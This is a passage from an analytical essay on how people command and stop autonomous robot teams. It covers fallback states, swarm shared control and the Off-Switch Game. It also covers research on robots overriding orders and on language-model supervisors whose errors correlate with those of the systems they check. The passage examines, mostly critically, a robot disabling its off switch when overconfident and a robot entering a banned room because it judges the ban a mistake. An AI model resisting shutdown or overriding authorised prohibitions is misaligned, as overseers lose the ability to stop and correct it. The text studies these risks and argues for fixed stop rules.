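Practice helps operators only if the robots accept their input and respond predictably. Autonomy is commandable if people can understand, redirect and stop it during a mission, and can predict how it will respond. The software must meet different requirements for each of the operator's three roles.

To catch failures, the operator must be able to observe the robots and predict what they would do if nothing were wrong. The operator could recognize that something was wrong when a corner of the map stopped growing only because they expected it to grow.

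To use outside information, the operator needs inputs that change the robots' estimates or priorities, such as a probability map or priority regions. If a witness called about the basement, an operator with only a joystick would have to drive the robots there one at a time.

The operator must be able to change the mission by editing goals while tasks are running. HECTOR, the simulated fleet developed by Wang and colleagues, lets the operator add a mission, cancel one without disrupting the others, change a deadline or priority, and assign particular robots to a mission. For the gas leak, the operator would cancel the search for survivors, add a search for gas, and assign the robot with the gas sensor to it.

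As with plays, what keeps running after an edit depends on how the operator divided the work. Wang and colleagues also warn that conventional planners can keep swapping robots between tasks when conditions change. If a small edit sends half the team somewhere new, the operator can't easily predict its effect, so the planner should leave robots on their current tasks unless moving them brings a large benefit.

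### Observable, predictable, directable

Johnson, Jonker, van Riemsdijk, Sierhuis and their co-authors built a design method, Coactive Design, around similar requirements. They want robots to behave less like remote-controlled tools or independent machines and more like teammates, with people and robots depending on each other. This requires three properties, which *A Design Trajectory Map of Human-AI Collaborative Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2024) defines roughly as follows. The last column applies them to the damaged building.

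| Property | Meaning | A feature that would provide it |
|---|---|---|
| Observability | People and robots can observe each other's status and what each knows about the task and surroundings | A map showing each robot's task and what each room has been searched for |
| Predictability | Each can foresee the other's actions well enough to rely on them | A preview of which robots will change task, shown before the operator confirms an order |
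| Directability | Each can direct the other's behaviour | A control that redirects one robot, a group or the whole team |

The properties apply to the operator as well as the robots. If the software can detect that the operator is busy driving one robot, another robot that needs an answer can do something else while it waits.

*A Fast, Autonomous, Bipedal Walking Behavior over Rapid Regions* (2022) describes one team's use of the method on a two-legged robot. The operator sees a live three-dimensional scene with the robot, its laser measurements and the flat surfaces it has detected. The operator places a goal, the software plans a path to it, and by default an operator reviews what the robot is about to do. If the robot falls, the software clears its internal state and waits for a new goal, because the robot might otherwise start walking again as soon as somebody stood it up.

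Reviewing every plan is more practical with one robot than with a team. If four robots each proposed a new path every 30 seconds, the operator would have to review one every 7.5 seconds on average. The operator could instead review only certain plans, such as those that would send a robot into a new area or have it use force.

Designers who use Coactive Design chart how people and robots depend on each other in each part of the work, choose which of these relationships to support, then build the features and test the result. According to *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (2026), Team IHMC designed its operator interface this way for the 2015 DARPA Robotics Challenge, and a later analysis linked the method to the team's success. With only one team's result, we can't separate the effect of the method from the effects of good engineers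 and a good robot. *A Design Trajectory Map* also criticises Coactive Design for neglecting robustness and security. This gap is serious because a control that lets an operator redirect a robot might let an intruder do the same.

### Who can stop a robot

A person standing next to a robot should be able to stop it, as CSIRO's safety observers could. The operator should be able to stop any robot or the whole team. Restarting should require more authority than stopping, because a robot that restarts needlessly can injure someone who has moved close to it, while a needless stop usually just delays the work by a few minutes.

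Two people may also stop the same robot for different reasons. Suppose the operator stops it because of the gas, and a firefighter presses the button on its back before freeing a cable from its tracks. If the operator then clears the stop from the van, the robot could start moving while the firefighter's hand is still in the tracks. The software should record the two stops separately and keep the robot still until both people have cleared theirs. *Extended Reality as a Mediation Layer for Situated Human Control* (2026) lists roles and handover among what an interface must handle when several people share control.

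The robot also has to check who sent an order and when. In the letters published with Interiano's, May Mobility writes that its system blocks unauthorised and expired commands. Expiry makes sense for an order to proceed, since a gap in traffic may close before the order arrives, but less sense for an order to stop, because a late stop is usually better than none.

### How the order reaches every robot

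To stop a team, an operator can broadcast a stop order, have each robot confirm it, and keep repeating it to those that haven't. The operator's screen should list the robots that haven't confirmed, so that nobody enters a room assuming every robot has stopped. This method can't stop a robot that is out of contact.

Alternatively, the robots can be built to move only while they keep receiving permission. Suppose the van sends each robot a signal every second, and a robot stops if it misses three in a row. A robot travelling at half a metre per second then stops within a metre and a half of losing contact, even if no stop order can reach it. But radio links often drop signals, and if each signal has an independent 10% chance of being lost, each robot will stop needlessly about once every 18 minutes. If the robot waits for six missed signals instead, needless stops fall to about one every 13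 days of operation, while the stopping distance rises only to three metres.

A robot in a radio dead zone may miss every signal, though, and under this rule it would stop where nobody could tell it to start again. Robots that explore basements therefore need permission to work out of contact for a limited time. If the limit is ten minutes, a robot could keep working for up to ten minutes after the operator orders a stop. That may be acceptable for a robot that only takes pictures, but a robot that opens valves should have a much shorter limit.

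### Where a robot should stop

When the limit runs out, the robot enters its fallback state, the safe condition for a robot that can't continue or has lost contact. Standing still is the simplest choice, but it can be dangerous:

| What the robot is doing | What could go wrong if it stops there | A better fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Climbing the only open stairwell | It blocks crews and casualties | Continue to the next landing |
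| Holding up a beam | It drops the beam if its motors lose power | Lock its joints and hold still |
| Searching beyond radio range | Nobody can contact it | Return to the last place with a signal |
| Flying over the roof | It falls, or hovers until its battery is flat | Land in an area that the operator has marked |

Two robots carrying the beam together also need a shared fallback, because if one stops while the other keeps walking, they could drop the load.

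The firefighter with a hand near the tracks can't wait for a robot to move to a better place. The operator therefore needs two commands, one that halts all movement immediately and one that sends each robot to its fallback position.

For road vehicles, engineers call the fallback state the minimal risk condition. Interiano writes that if no assistant answers an Aurora truck, it would carry out a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway. Motional says that if a car loses contact while an assistant is helping it, the car moves to a safe position or stays in one, and comes to a controlled stop. If an assistant can't resolve a problem remotely, Motional may send someone to the car. Waymo says its cars can keep driving without contact until they find a suitable place to pull over. These are the companies' own descriptions, and their letters include no test results showing how often the cars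 reach such a place.

A stop that protects the passengers can endanger other people, as San Francisco's firefighters found when stalled taxis blocked their way. Designers should therefore judge a fallback state by its effect on everyone nearby, and somebody needs a way to move a robot that has stopped in the wrong place. If a Waymo car stops beside the shoulder of a fast road, a specially trained assistant can use a tool to prompt it to move forward at 2 mph, with the steering at a fixed angle, until it is out of the lane. As of Waymo's February 2026 letter, nobody had used the tool outside training.

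Aurora, by contrast, builds its trucks without remote control of the steering, brakes or accelerator. This prevents intruders from driving a truck remotely, but it also prevents Aurora's own staff from doing so, even when one has stopped in a bad place.

### When the operator is the weak point

A team that carried out every order immediately and completely would be only as reliable as its operator. Swarms are attractive largely because no one part's failure can bring down the whole system, but Crandall, Anderson and colleagues (2017) point out in *Human-Swarm Interaction as Shared Control* that an operator with full authority over a swarm becomes a single point of failure.

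In a simulation, 100 robots chose a new base the way honeybees choose a nest. Explorers that found a site returned to the hub to advertise it, spending longer on good sites, and other robots went to assess it. Once enough robots had gathered at one site, the swarm moved there. In eight of ten test environments, most of the robots ended up at the best site without help. In the other two, fewer than 10% did, and about 70% settled for a worse site. Both had an adequate site near the hub, while the best site was further away, near traps and obstacles.

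An operator who knew the area could help in such cases, but the result depends on how strongly the robots respond. Suppose the operator learns of a threat to the hub that the robots can't yet sense, and places a virtual beacon to draw them away. If the beacon is too weak, they may choose a good site that is still in danger, and if it is too strong, they may settle for a poor site beside it and miss a better one outside the danger area.

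Crandall and colleagues propose shared control, in which the swarm treats the operator's input as one more piece of information. Their interface has "bug bait", which attracts robots, and "bug bomb", which repels them. Each robot has a chance of ignoring either one. The effect expires after a while, and the operator has to wait before using the tool again. These limits prevent a distracted operator from leaving the swarm stuck and make it hard for a mistaken one to send every robot to a poor site.

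Giving each robot a chance of ignoring a beacon helps when the operator places one in the wrong area. Suppose this happens in a swarm of 100 robots, and each robot that keeps exploring elsewhere has a 5% chance of finding the best site. If all 100 follow the beacon, none will find the site. If each has a 20% chance of ignoring the beacon, about 20 keep exploring, and the chance that at least one finds the site is about 64%. If each has a 50% chance of ignoring it, that figure rises to about 92%, but then only about half the swarm responds when the operator is right.

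Crandall and colleagues expect a swarm to become less fault-tolerant as its operator gains influence. They hope that a good design can allow moderate influence with little loss of fault tolerance, and they sketch several curves that the trade-off might follow. They measured none of these curves and had not yet tested their preliminary interface design with users.

Shared control works for advice, but a prohibition has to be a hard constraint, as with the density drawings, and has to hold until someone lifts it. If each robot had a 20% chance of ignoring an emergency stop, about 20 of the 100 would keep moving. A repellent that expired after ten minutes would let robots into the boiler room while it was still full of gas.

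Software can also change how much control the operator has during the mission. *Characterization of Indicators for Adaptive Human-Swarm Teaming* (2022) reviews systems that give the swarm more autonomy when the operator seems overloaded, and less when the operator's attention lapses. An overloaded operator may struggle to decide what to hand over, which is a good reason to automate the decision. But the software has to identify the cause of a problem. If the robots are finding few victims, the cause could be the swarm, the operator or the way they interact. Each change in autonomy also makes the robots' response to orders less predictable, so the display should show the change and the operator should be able to reverse it.

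### A robot that could ignore its off switch

An order can also fail because the robot's software calculates that disobeying would give a better result. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses a simple model to work out when a robot has a reason to let a person switch it off.

In the game, the robot is considering an action and can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the person either allows the action or switches the robot off. The robot aims to produce whatever the person values, but it is uncertain how much the person would value this action.

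Suppose the robot is considering forcing a jammed door. It estimates a 0.6 probability that this is worth +10, because there is a room to search behind the door, and a 0.4 probability that it is worth −20, because the door is holding up the ceiling. Forcing the door is then worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot waits for a person who always decides correctly, the person allows the action only when it is good, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 on average. Waiting for such a person is never worse than forcing the door or switching off, and it is better whenever the action could turn out either good or bad.

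If the person makes the wrong decision at rate e, waiting is worth:

0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 20 × e = 6 − 14e

This is better than switching off as long as e is below about 0.43, so even a rather unreliable person is worth waiting for.

Now suppose the robot's estimate that the door is safe to force is 0.95. Acting immediately is worth 8.5, and waiting is worth 9.5 − 10.5e. Waiting is better only if e is below about 0.095. The table repeats the calculation for other estimates:

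| Estimated probability that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting for a perfect judge | Waiting is best if the person's error rate is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −2 | 6 | 43% |
| 0.8 | 4 | 8 | 33% |
| 0.95 | 8.5 | 9.5 | 9.5% |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |

A person who is wrong one time in ten is worth waiting for in the first two rows but not in the last two. The only thing that changes between the rows is the robot's confidence.

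The calculation uses the robot's estimate even if that estimate is wrong. If the robot puts the probability at 0.99 when it is really 0.6, it calculates that forcing the door is worth 9.7, when the true average is −2. The robot is most likely to make this mistake when it lacks a fact that the operator has. For example, a caretaker might have just phoned the van to say which doors are holding up the ceiling. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that even a robot with perfect knowledge of what a person values could choose a disastrous action if it lacked such a fact.

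The single error rate is a simplification, because in the paper's model people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. With one plausible setting, a person would wrongly block the +10 action 12% of the time and wrongly allow the −20 action 2% of the time. When the robot's estimate is 0.95, waiting is then worth about 8.35, slightly less than acting. Almost all of the loss comes from the person blocking good actions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the model to any pattern of beliefs and errors, and shows that the robot's choice depends on five statistics.

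Designers could make robots less confident, but too much uncertainty makes a robot less useful. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a robot that was more uncertain than the evidence justified produced less value, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from. The researchers conclude that an overconfident robot will be hard to correct and an underconfident one will be ineffective.

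The game models a single decision and doesn't describe any robot in service. It also assumes that the robot can learn what the person values only from the person's choice. If the robot had another source, it might have a reason to disable the switch, learn more and then decide. Still, the game exposes a weakness in relying on a robot's own reasons for deferring to people, because those reasons weaken as the robot becomes more confident. Accepting commands may therefore have to be a fixed rule that the planner can't weigh against the value of the mission. A stop button, for example, could cut power to the tracks directly instead of sending the planner a request.

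Robots that learn from experience need a further safeguard, because frequent interruptions can affect what they learn. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, Orseau and Armstrong showed that some learning methods can still find the behaviour that would be best without interruptions, provided the interruptions are suitably limited.

### Should a robot follow every order?

A fixed rule of obedience also has a drawback, because people give bad orders. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) models a person who gives a robot one order after another. The robot can follow each order or do something else, and it uses the orders to learn what the person values.

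If the person sometimes makes mistakes, a robot with a correct model can do better than one that always obeys. It learns what the person wants, recognises orders that don't serve that purpose, and over time comes to follow only the orders that are best. A designer who insists on complete obedience gives up this advantage, which in the long run is larger the more mistakes the person makes.

The argument depends on the robot's model including everything the person cares about. When Milli and colleagues removed some of these features in simulation, the robot obeyed less than it should have and could do worse than a blindly obedient robot. When they added irrelevant features, the robot obeyed more than it would have with the correct model but still did better than a blindly obedient one. They therefore recommend including too many features in the model rather than too few.

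A robot may be unable to interpret a good order if its model leaves out a feature that the order depends on. Suppose the model scores plans only in proportion to their speed. The best plan is then always the fastest or the slowest, depending on whether the model counts speed as good or bad. The operator orders half speed because the search is urgent but dust is hiding holes in the floor. No setting of the model makes half speed the best choice, so the robot will never follow the order.

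A change of mission can expose the same problem. Software that measures success only by survivors found and ground covered cannot represent the danger of an explosion. If the commander bans robots from the boiler room because of that danger, the software will treat the ban as a mistake that leaves a room unsearched, and a robot designed to correct people's mistakes might go in.

Milli and colleagues propose a check for features missing from a robot's model. The robot obeys its first ten orders, whatever they are. For each one, it tests whether its model, given only that order, would have chosen the same action. If the model often fails this test, it is probably missing a feature, and the robot goes on obeying. In simulation, robots that used the check did better when features were missing and just as well when none were. Collecting these orders during exercises would be sensible for a rescue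 team, but an exercise without a gas leak wouldn't reveal that the model has no feature for gas.

Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but that for now designers should make them err on the side of obedience. This seems right for robot teams, since their operators are there largely to supply what the designers left out.

### When refusing is right

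Some orders are still dangerous to follow. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say it would be irresponsible to give a toddler travelling alone in a driverless car an off switch, and Milli and colleagues say a car shouldn't let a child accidentally turn on manual driving. A designer can handle both cases by deciding who may give orders, so that the car ignores the child but still obeys every authorised stop.

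A harder case is an authorised operator who is mistaken or has outdated information. In a video that Waymo describes in its letter, an assistant suggests a route, but the car waits because it has detected a cyclist about to cross the path. Motional writes that its cars won't carry out a suggested manoeuvre if an object is in the way. Refusing is reasonable in these cases because the car's sensors detect the hazard directly, the assistant's picture may be a moment old, and the car can wait safely. The ability to refuse helps much less when the robot can't judge the danger itself, as when a Waymo accepted a wrong answer about a school bus.

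How far a robot should be able to overrule a person therefore depends on the order:

| Order | What the robot should do if its own calculation disagrees |
|---|---|
| "Halt" | Halt, and report any danger in staying there |
| "Stay out of the boiler room" | Stay out until an authorised person lifts the ban |
| "Drive through that doorway" | Refuse if its sensors detect a hazard, and report what they detected |
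| "Try the basement first" | Weigh the advice against what the team has found |

In the third row, the robot shouldn't refuse an order just because it rates the plan poorly. If its map suggests that the room behind the doorway is empty, it can tell the operator, but it should still go, because the operator may know about someone inside.

The robot's sensors can also be wrong. A laser scanner can register steam from a burst pipe as a solid obstacle, and the robot then might not pass through it to reach a casualty. The operator needs a way to override the robot, preferably one that limits the damage if the obstacle is real. Tesla has something like this for robotaxis stuck in a bad position. As a last resort, an assistant can take direct control of the stopped car and drive it at up to 10 mph. But according to Tesla's letter, the car's driving software has to grant the assistant access, and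 the letter doesn't say what happens if that software has failed.

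## Which reasons would remain if the autonomy were much better?

Override controls are worth building only if somebody will still need them. If the robots in the damaged building became ten times as reliable and planned better than any operator, only some of the reasons for keeping a person in the van would weaken. Some of the remaining reasons might call for a person other than an operator, such as the witness or the incident commander.

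### Failures get rarer and harder to catch

Better software reduces the need for rescues, but it can also make the operator worse at them. In the 1993 flight simulation, volunteers caught 82% of faults when the automation's reliability kept changing, but only 33% when it was constant. Suppose a robot operator catches stalls at the same rates. If 10 missions in 100 stall and the operator catches 82% of the stalls, about 1.8 go uncaught. If better software reduces this to one stall per 100 missions but the operator catches only 33%, about 0.67 go uncaught. Although stalls fall by a factor of 10, uncaught stalls fall by a factor of less than three. The operator now rescues about one mission in 300 instead of one in 12, and a warehouse might well stop paying somebody to do that.

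Reliability figures also apply only to the conditions they were measured in. CSIRO's robots worked well in caves, but outdoors they kept heading for gigantic frontiers, the boundaries between mapped and unmapped space. A taxi company can learn from a new failure and update every car, as Waymo did after the power cut, so this reason for an operator should fade fastest in fleets that repeat the same job. It should fade more slowly for rescue teams, which may never search two similar buildings.

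Chen and colleagues write that no general-purpose criterion reliably predicts whether an autonomous plan will stay feasible and safe until it finishes. Barca doesn't expect swarms to operate fully autonomously in unstructured, changing surroundings soon, because the swarms lack human-like general intelligence. But he takes that forecast from the 2015 survey by Kolling and colleagues, which predates the language models now used to plan for robots.

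### Information can reach the robots without an operator

Engineers can connect robots to many sources of outside information, and the benefit can be large. When Chen and colleagues removed the stored background knowledge from their simulated system, its plan quality fell from 9.8 to 5.4. Removing the human check instead lowered it by about as much, to 5.9.

Robots will still need information from people, though not necessarily through an operator. People had to write the library, and no library contains what a witness saw ten minutes ago. *LLM-Based Generalizable Hierarchical Task Planning and Execution for Heterogeneous Robot Teams* (Borate, Rai B and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which people can type information, corrections or new commands to a robot team at any time, and a language model changes the plan. A later version could take the witness's phone call directly.

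An operator would still be useful if callers don't know what the robots need, or if the same rumour arrives through five channels. But handling these situations takes skill, and software may get better at it.

### The mission belongs to the people who set it

Robots with much better autonomy would still need a person to tell them when the goal changes. If a commander switches them from looking for survivors to looking for gas, they cannot detect that decision before the commander makes it. Software might predict the switch, but if it were right 95 times in 100, it would start five missions that nobody ever ordered and 95 before anyone had authorized them.

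The commander can delegate some of this in advance, for example by ordering the robots to start a gas search whenever a sensor reads above a set level. The robots can then change tasks without asking, while still acting on the commander's orders. Advance orders cover only the events that somebody thought of, so someone must also be able to reach the robots during the mission.

Robots should therefore need a commander and a channel to that commander for as long as they work for people, but an operator who only translates orders could be replaced.

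### An AI system in the operator's chair

If software can take the calls and relay the orders, it might do the rest of the operator's job too. An AI supervisor wouldn't get bored, and several copies could work on different problems at once.

Borate and colleagues tested something close to this on real robots. In their system, CoMuRoS, a supervising language model divides up the work, and each robot has its own language model that writes the code for its task and selects which events to report. In one experiment, a four-legged robot was carrying an object on its back when the researchers knocked the object off. The supervising model sent over a small wheeled robot with an arm and instructed the four-legged robot to sit so that the arm could reach its back. Both robots then resumed their original tasks. This worked in nine of ten trials. In the tenth, the model put the steps in the wrong order.

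In another experiment, an arm had to push a ball off a table into a box carried by three robots, and it succeeded in all eight trials. The researchers then moved the table slightly so that the ball would miss. No robot could pick up the ball, so the model prompted the user to put it in the box, and all five of these trials succeeded. This is encouraging but weak evidence of reliability, because a system that worked only 55% of the time would succeed in all five trials about one time in 20. The usual roles were also reversed, since the software detected the failure and the person did the physical work.

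In *Persistent LLM Orchestration of Heterogeneous Robot Teams*, Mendoza, Tuck and colleagues (2026) simulated a harder task. Fire spread for almost 14 hours of mission time through a street grid 2.5 kilometres across. Small groups of people appeared and moved about, and drones and ground robots had to escort them to safety before a deadline passed or the fire reached them.

A language model supervised the team. It could assign drones to a standing patrol, which ran without further orders, and create tasks for the other robots. The system consulted the model when a task failed, when the robots finished their tasks or when something important changed on the map. The researchers compared several designs over five runs each:

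| Design | People rescued |
|---|---|
| Full system | 98.1% |
| Without the standing patrol | 93.1% |
| Best earlier design | 89% |
| Full system, but the model rereads its whole history each time | 83.1% |
| Design based on CoMuRoS | 32.5% |

About 35 people appeared in an average run, so the full system rescued roughly three more than the best earlier design. That lead is uncertain because there were only five runs.

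The large gap between the CoMuRoS design's 32.5% and the other results arose because its supervisor tended to send the fast drones to escort people and repeatedly ruled out further exploration on the grounds that the robots had seen every region once. But people were still moving into streets that had been empty. The full system avoided this mistake because the model received a summary of how long ago the robots had last observed each region.

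The comparison is a little unfair to CoMuRoS. Mendoza and colleagues rebuilt its main mechanisms for their simulator but left out its chat interface, so nobody could correct the supervisor during a run. The results were still poor when they tried a mission statement that mentioned people leaving their houses. An operator watching the map might have noticed that the drones had stopped searching.

When a robot detected a failure, these supervisors did much of the operator's first job, recovering from it. CoMuRoS could also receive outside information and new goals, but a person had to supply them. Mendoza and colleagues leave human input and mid-mission changes to future work.

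### Does the supervisor share the robots' blind spots?

In the fire simulation, a drone could fly over a group of people, miss them and report the street as clear, which made the patrol less likely to return. The AI supervisor worked from the same map, so it had no independent evidence that people were there. An operator in a van would see the same map, but could also learn about them from a phone call.

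The rules for consulting the supervisor can create another blind spot. In Mendoza and colleagues' system, the user declares in advance which kinds of objects and events matter. If the user didn't list gas, a gas reading wouldn't prompt a new plan, and the supervisor might not consider the reading until some other event prompted one.

Robots and supervisors that both use language models may also make the same mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared three models on 568 forecasting questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. The correlation between human forecasters' errors is usually 0.1 to 0.3.

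Suppose a robot planner is wrong 10% of the time, and so is the supervisor that checks it. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong 1% of the time. With a correlation of 0.2, both would be wrong 2.8% of the time, and with 0.77, 7.9%. At the higher correlation, the supervisor would miss almost eight of every ten planner errors. The 0.77 comes from forecasts, not robot plans, so the calculation shows only how much a shared weakness could matter.

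Better models may still make the same mistakes as one another. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors were more alike among accurate models and among models from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, and warns that people may defer to AI oversight just as its errors become harder to detect. A human operator could remain useful even if the software were more accurate, as long as the operator made different mistakes and the team had a good way to settle disagreements.

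Designers can reduce the overlap by giving the supervisor its own sensors or training it for the job. In *FPC-VLA* (2025), a supervisor trained on examples of robot failures predicted and corrected them better than general-purpose models did. But it watched one robot at a time, and training on known kinds of failure may not help with new ones. An AI supervisor also has to be reachable, and Mendoza and colleagues point out that a disaster may cut off access to large online models. They suggest a smaller model as a possible remedy.

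### Someone has to answer for the outcome

Responsibility, which Barca added to the original three reasons, would remain because it doesn't depend on the operator being better than the software. If a robot forces a door and brings down a ceiling on somebody, the injured person's family can ask the commander why the risk seemed acceptable, and a court can hold the commander or the manufacturer liable. An AI supervisor can produce an explanation, but it can't pay damages or lose a job, as a commander can.

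Accountability is a good reason to name a responsible person or organisation, but a weaker reason to put an operator in the van. A commander can take responsibility by approving the mission and its limits, or a manufacturer by certifying the robots. Özcan and Thomas-Friedrich argue that central control makes responsibility easier to assign and audit, because it is clear who has the authority to decide. Their argument is about how an organisation assigns authority, and it would hold even if the operator hardly ever intervened.

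Holding somebody responsible is also unfair if that person can't influence what happens. Blaming the operator of 174 vehicles for one vehicle's movement would protect the people who designed the arrangement from blame. To be responsible for a decision, an operator needs enough time and information to make it.

An approval can also go out of date. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) describes a hypothetical commander who sends a drone swarm against a tank formation that aerial reconnaissance detected 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered. If the drones break the laws of war while hunting them down one by one, it is unclear how far the commander who approved the original target is responsible.

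### What the rules on weapons require

The US military's main rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09. The Pentagon issued it in 2012 and updated it in January 2023 without changing its core, according to ASDNews' *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023). Under the directive, a weapon is autonomous if it can choose and attack targets without further operator input once it is switched on. A semi-autonomous weapon can attack only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected.

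All such weapons must allow people to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Just Security explains that this doesn't require constant control. The people who authorise and operate the weapons must follow the laws of war, safety rules and military doctrine. The right amount of judgment depends on the weapon, the surroundings, the time available and how the weapon might fail, and the United States said in 2016 that it had left the phrase vague for this reason.

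Some armed forces have a person make the decision even when the weapon could act without one. Anduril's Altius drone can carry out a whole mission by itself, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still decided whether to attack. If so, policy had given a person a task the drone could already do.

The directive may already have changed. On 5 June 2026, the president ordered an update within 90 days in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the 3 September deadline. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) calls for AI systems that people can steer and control, with clear lines of accountability. A week after the order, US senator Gallego (2026) asked the defense secretary in a letter how he would limit the risks if a revision reduced human judgment over the use of force.

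US targeting doctrine has also moved towards human supervision from outside the loop. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes a revision approved in April 2026 that foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and says future wars may require completely autonomous systems. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

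No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, although the laws of war apply to them. On 4 September 2026, a UN expert group agreed on elements for a possible international instrument, according to Prompt Media's *ONU discută reglementarea armelor autonome bazate pe inteligență artificială* (2026). In November, the states that belong to the UN convention on certain conventional weapons met in Geneva and gave experts two years to develop the instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. The convention works by consensus, so one country can block a rule.

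### What the rules on driverless vehicles require

Some road laws assign specific duties to a person or company in place of a driver. Germany's Road Traffic Act, as amended in 2021, requires driverless vehicles to have a "technical supervisor", a human who can deactivate the vehicle and approve a manoeuvre. The supervisor doesn't have to watch continuously, but must respond when the vehicle signals a problem. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for licensed operators responsible for detecting and dealing with problems on journeys when nobody inside the vehicle is in charge of it.

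The German law keeps a role for a person no matter how well the software performs. The British law places the duty to monitor on the operator, which can be a company, so it is less specific about who or what must do the monitoring.

### A human decision in principle, or for its results

Some people hold that a person must make certain decisions, even if a machine would make them better. They think taking a life requires a reason that somebody has weighed and can be asked to defend. According to Prompt Media, the UN's position is that responsibility can't pass to a machine. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) also warns that autonomous weapons could erode accountability for unlawful killings.

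The International Committee of the Red Cross wants to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable and those that directly target people. Better engineering could make a weapon predictable enough to avoid the first ban, but the second could still apply to a perfectly accurate weapon.

Others hold that a human decision is justified only by its results. The Pentagon's standard, as Just Security reads it, is closer to this view because it weighs risks case by case. Suppose software wrongly kills civilians in one attack in 1,000, and adding human approval raises that to two in 1,000 because people sometimes wrongly overrule the software. Someone who cares only about results would remove the approval step, while someone who requires a human decision in principle would keep it and have to justify the extra deaths.

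The principled view is hard to defend when the human decision is a formality. An operator who approves every recommendation within seconds hasn't weighed anything, so anyone who holds this view should also want fewer decisions per operator and more time for each. The results view depends on figures from past missions, which may not apply to the next one. It also requires people to choose which harms to count, however accurate the software becomes.

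The disagreement also matters in rescue work. Suppose two people are trapped and only one robot can carry them out. If only results matter, the software should choose whenever its choices save more lives. If a person must choose, the robot may have to wait for an answer while both casualties get worse. The commander could avoid the delay by setting a rule beforehand, such as taking the most badly injured first. But if the fire then changes direction and threatens the other casualty, the robot, much like the drones whose tanks have scattered, is left with a human decision that was made for a different situation.
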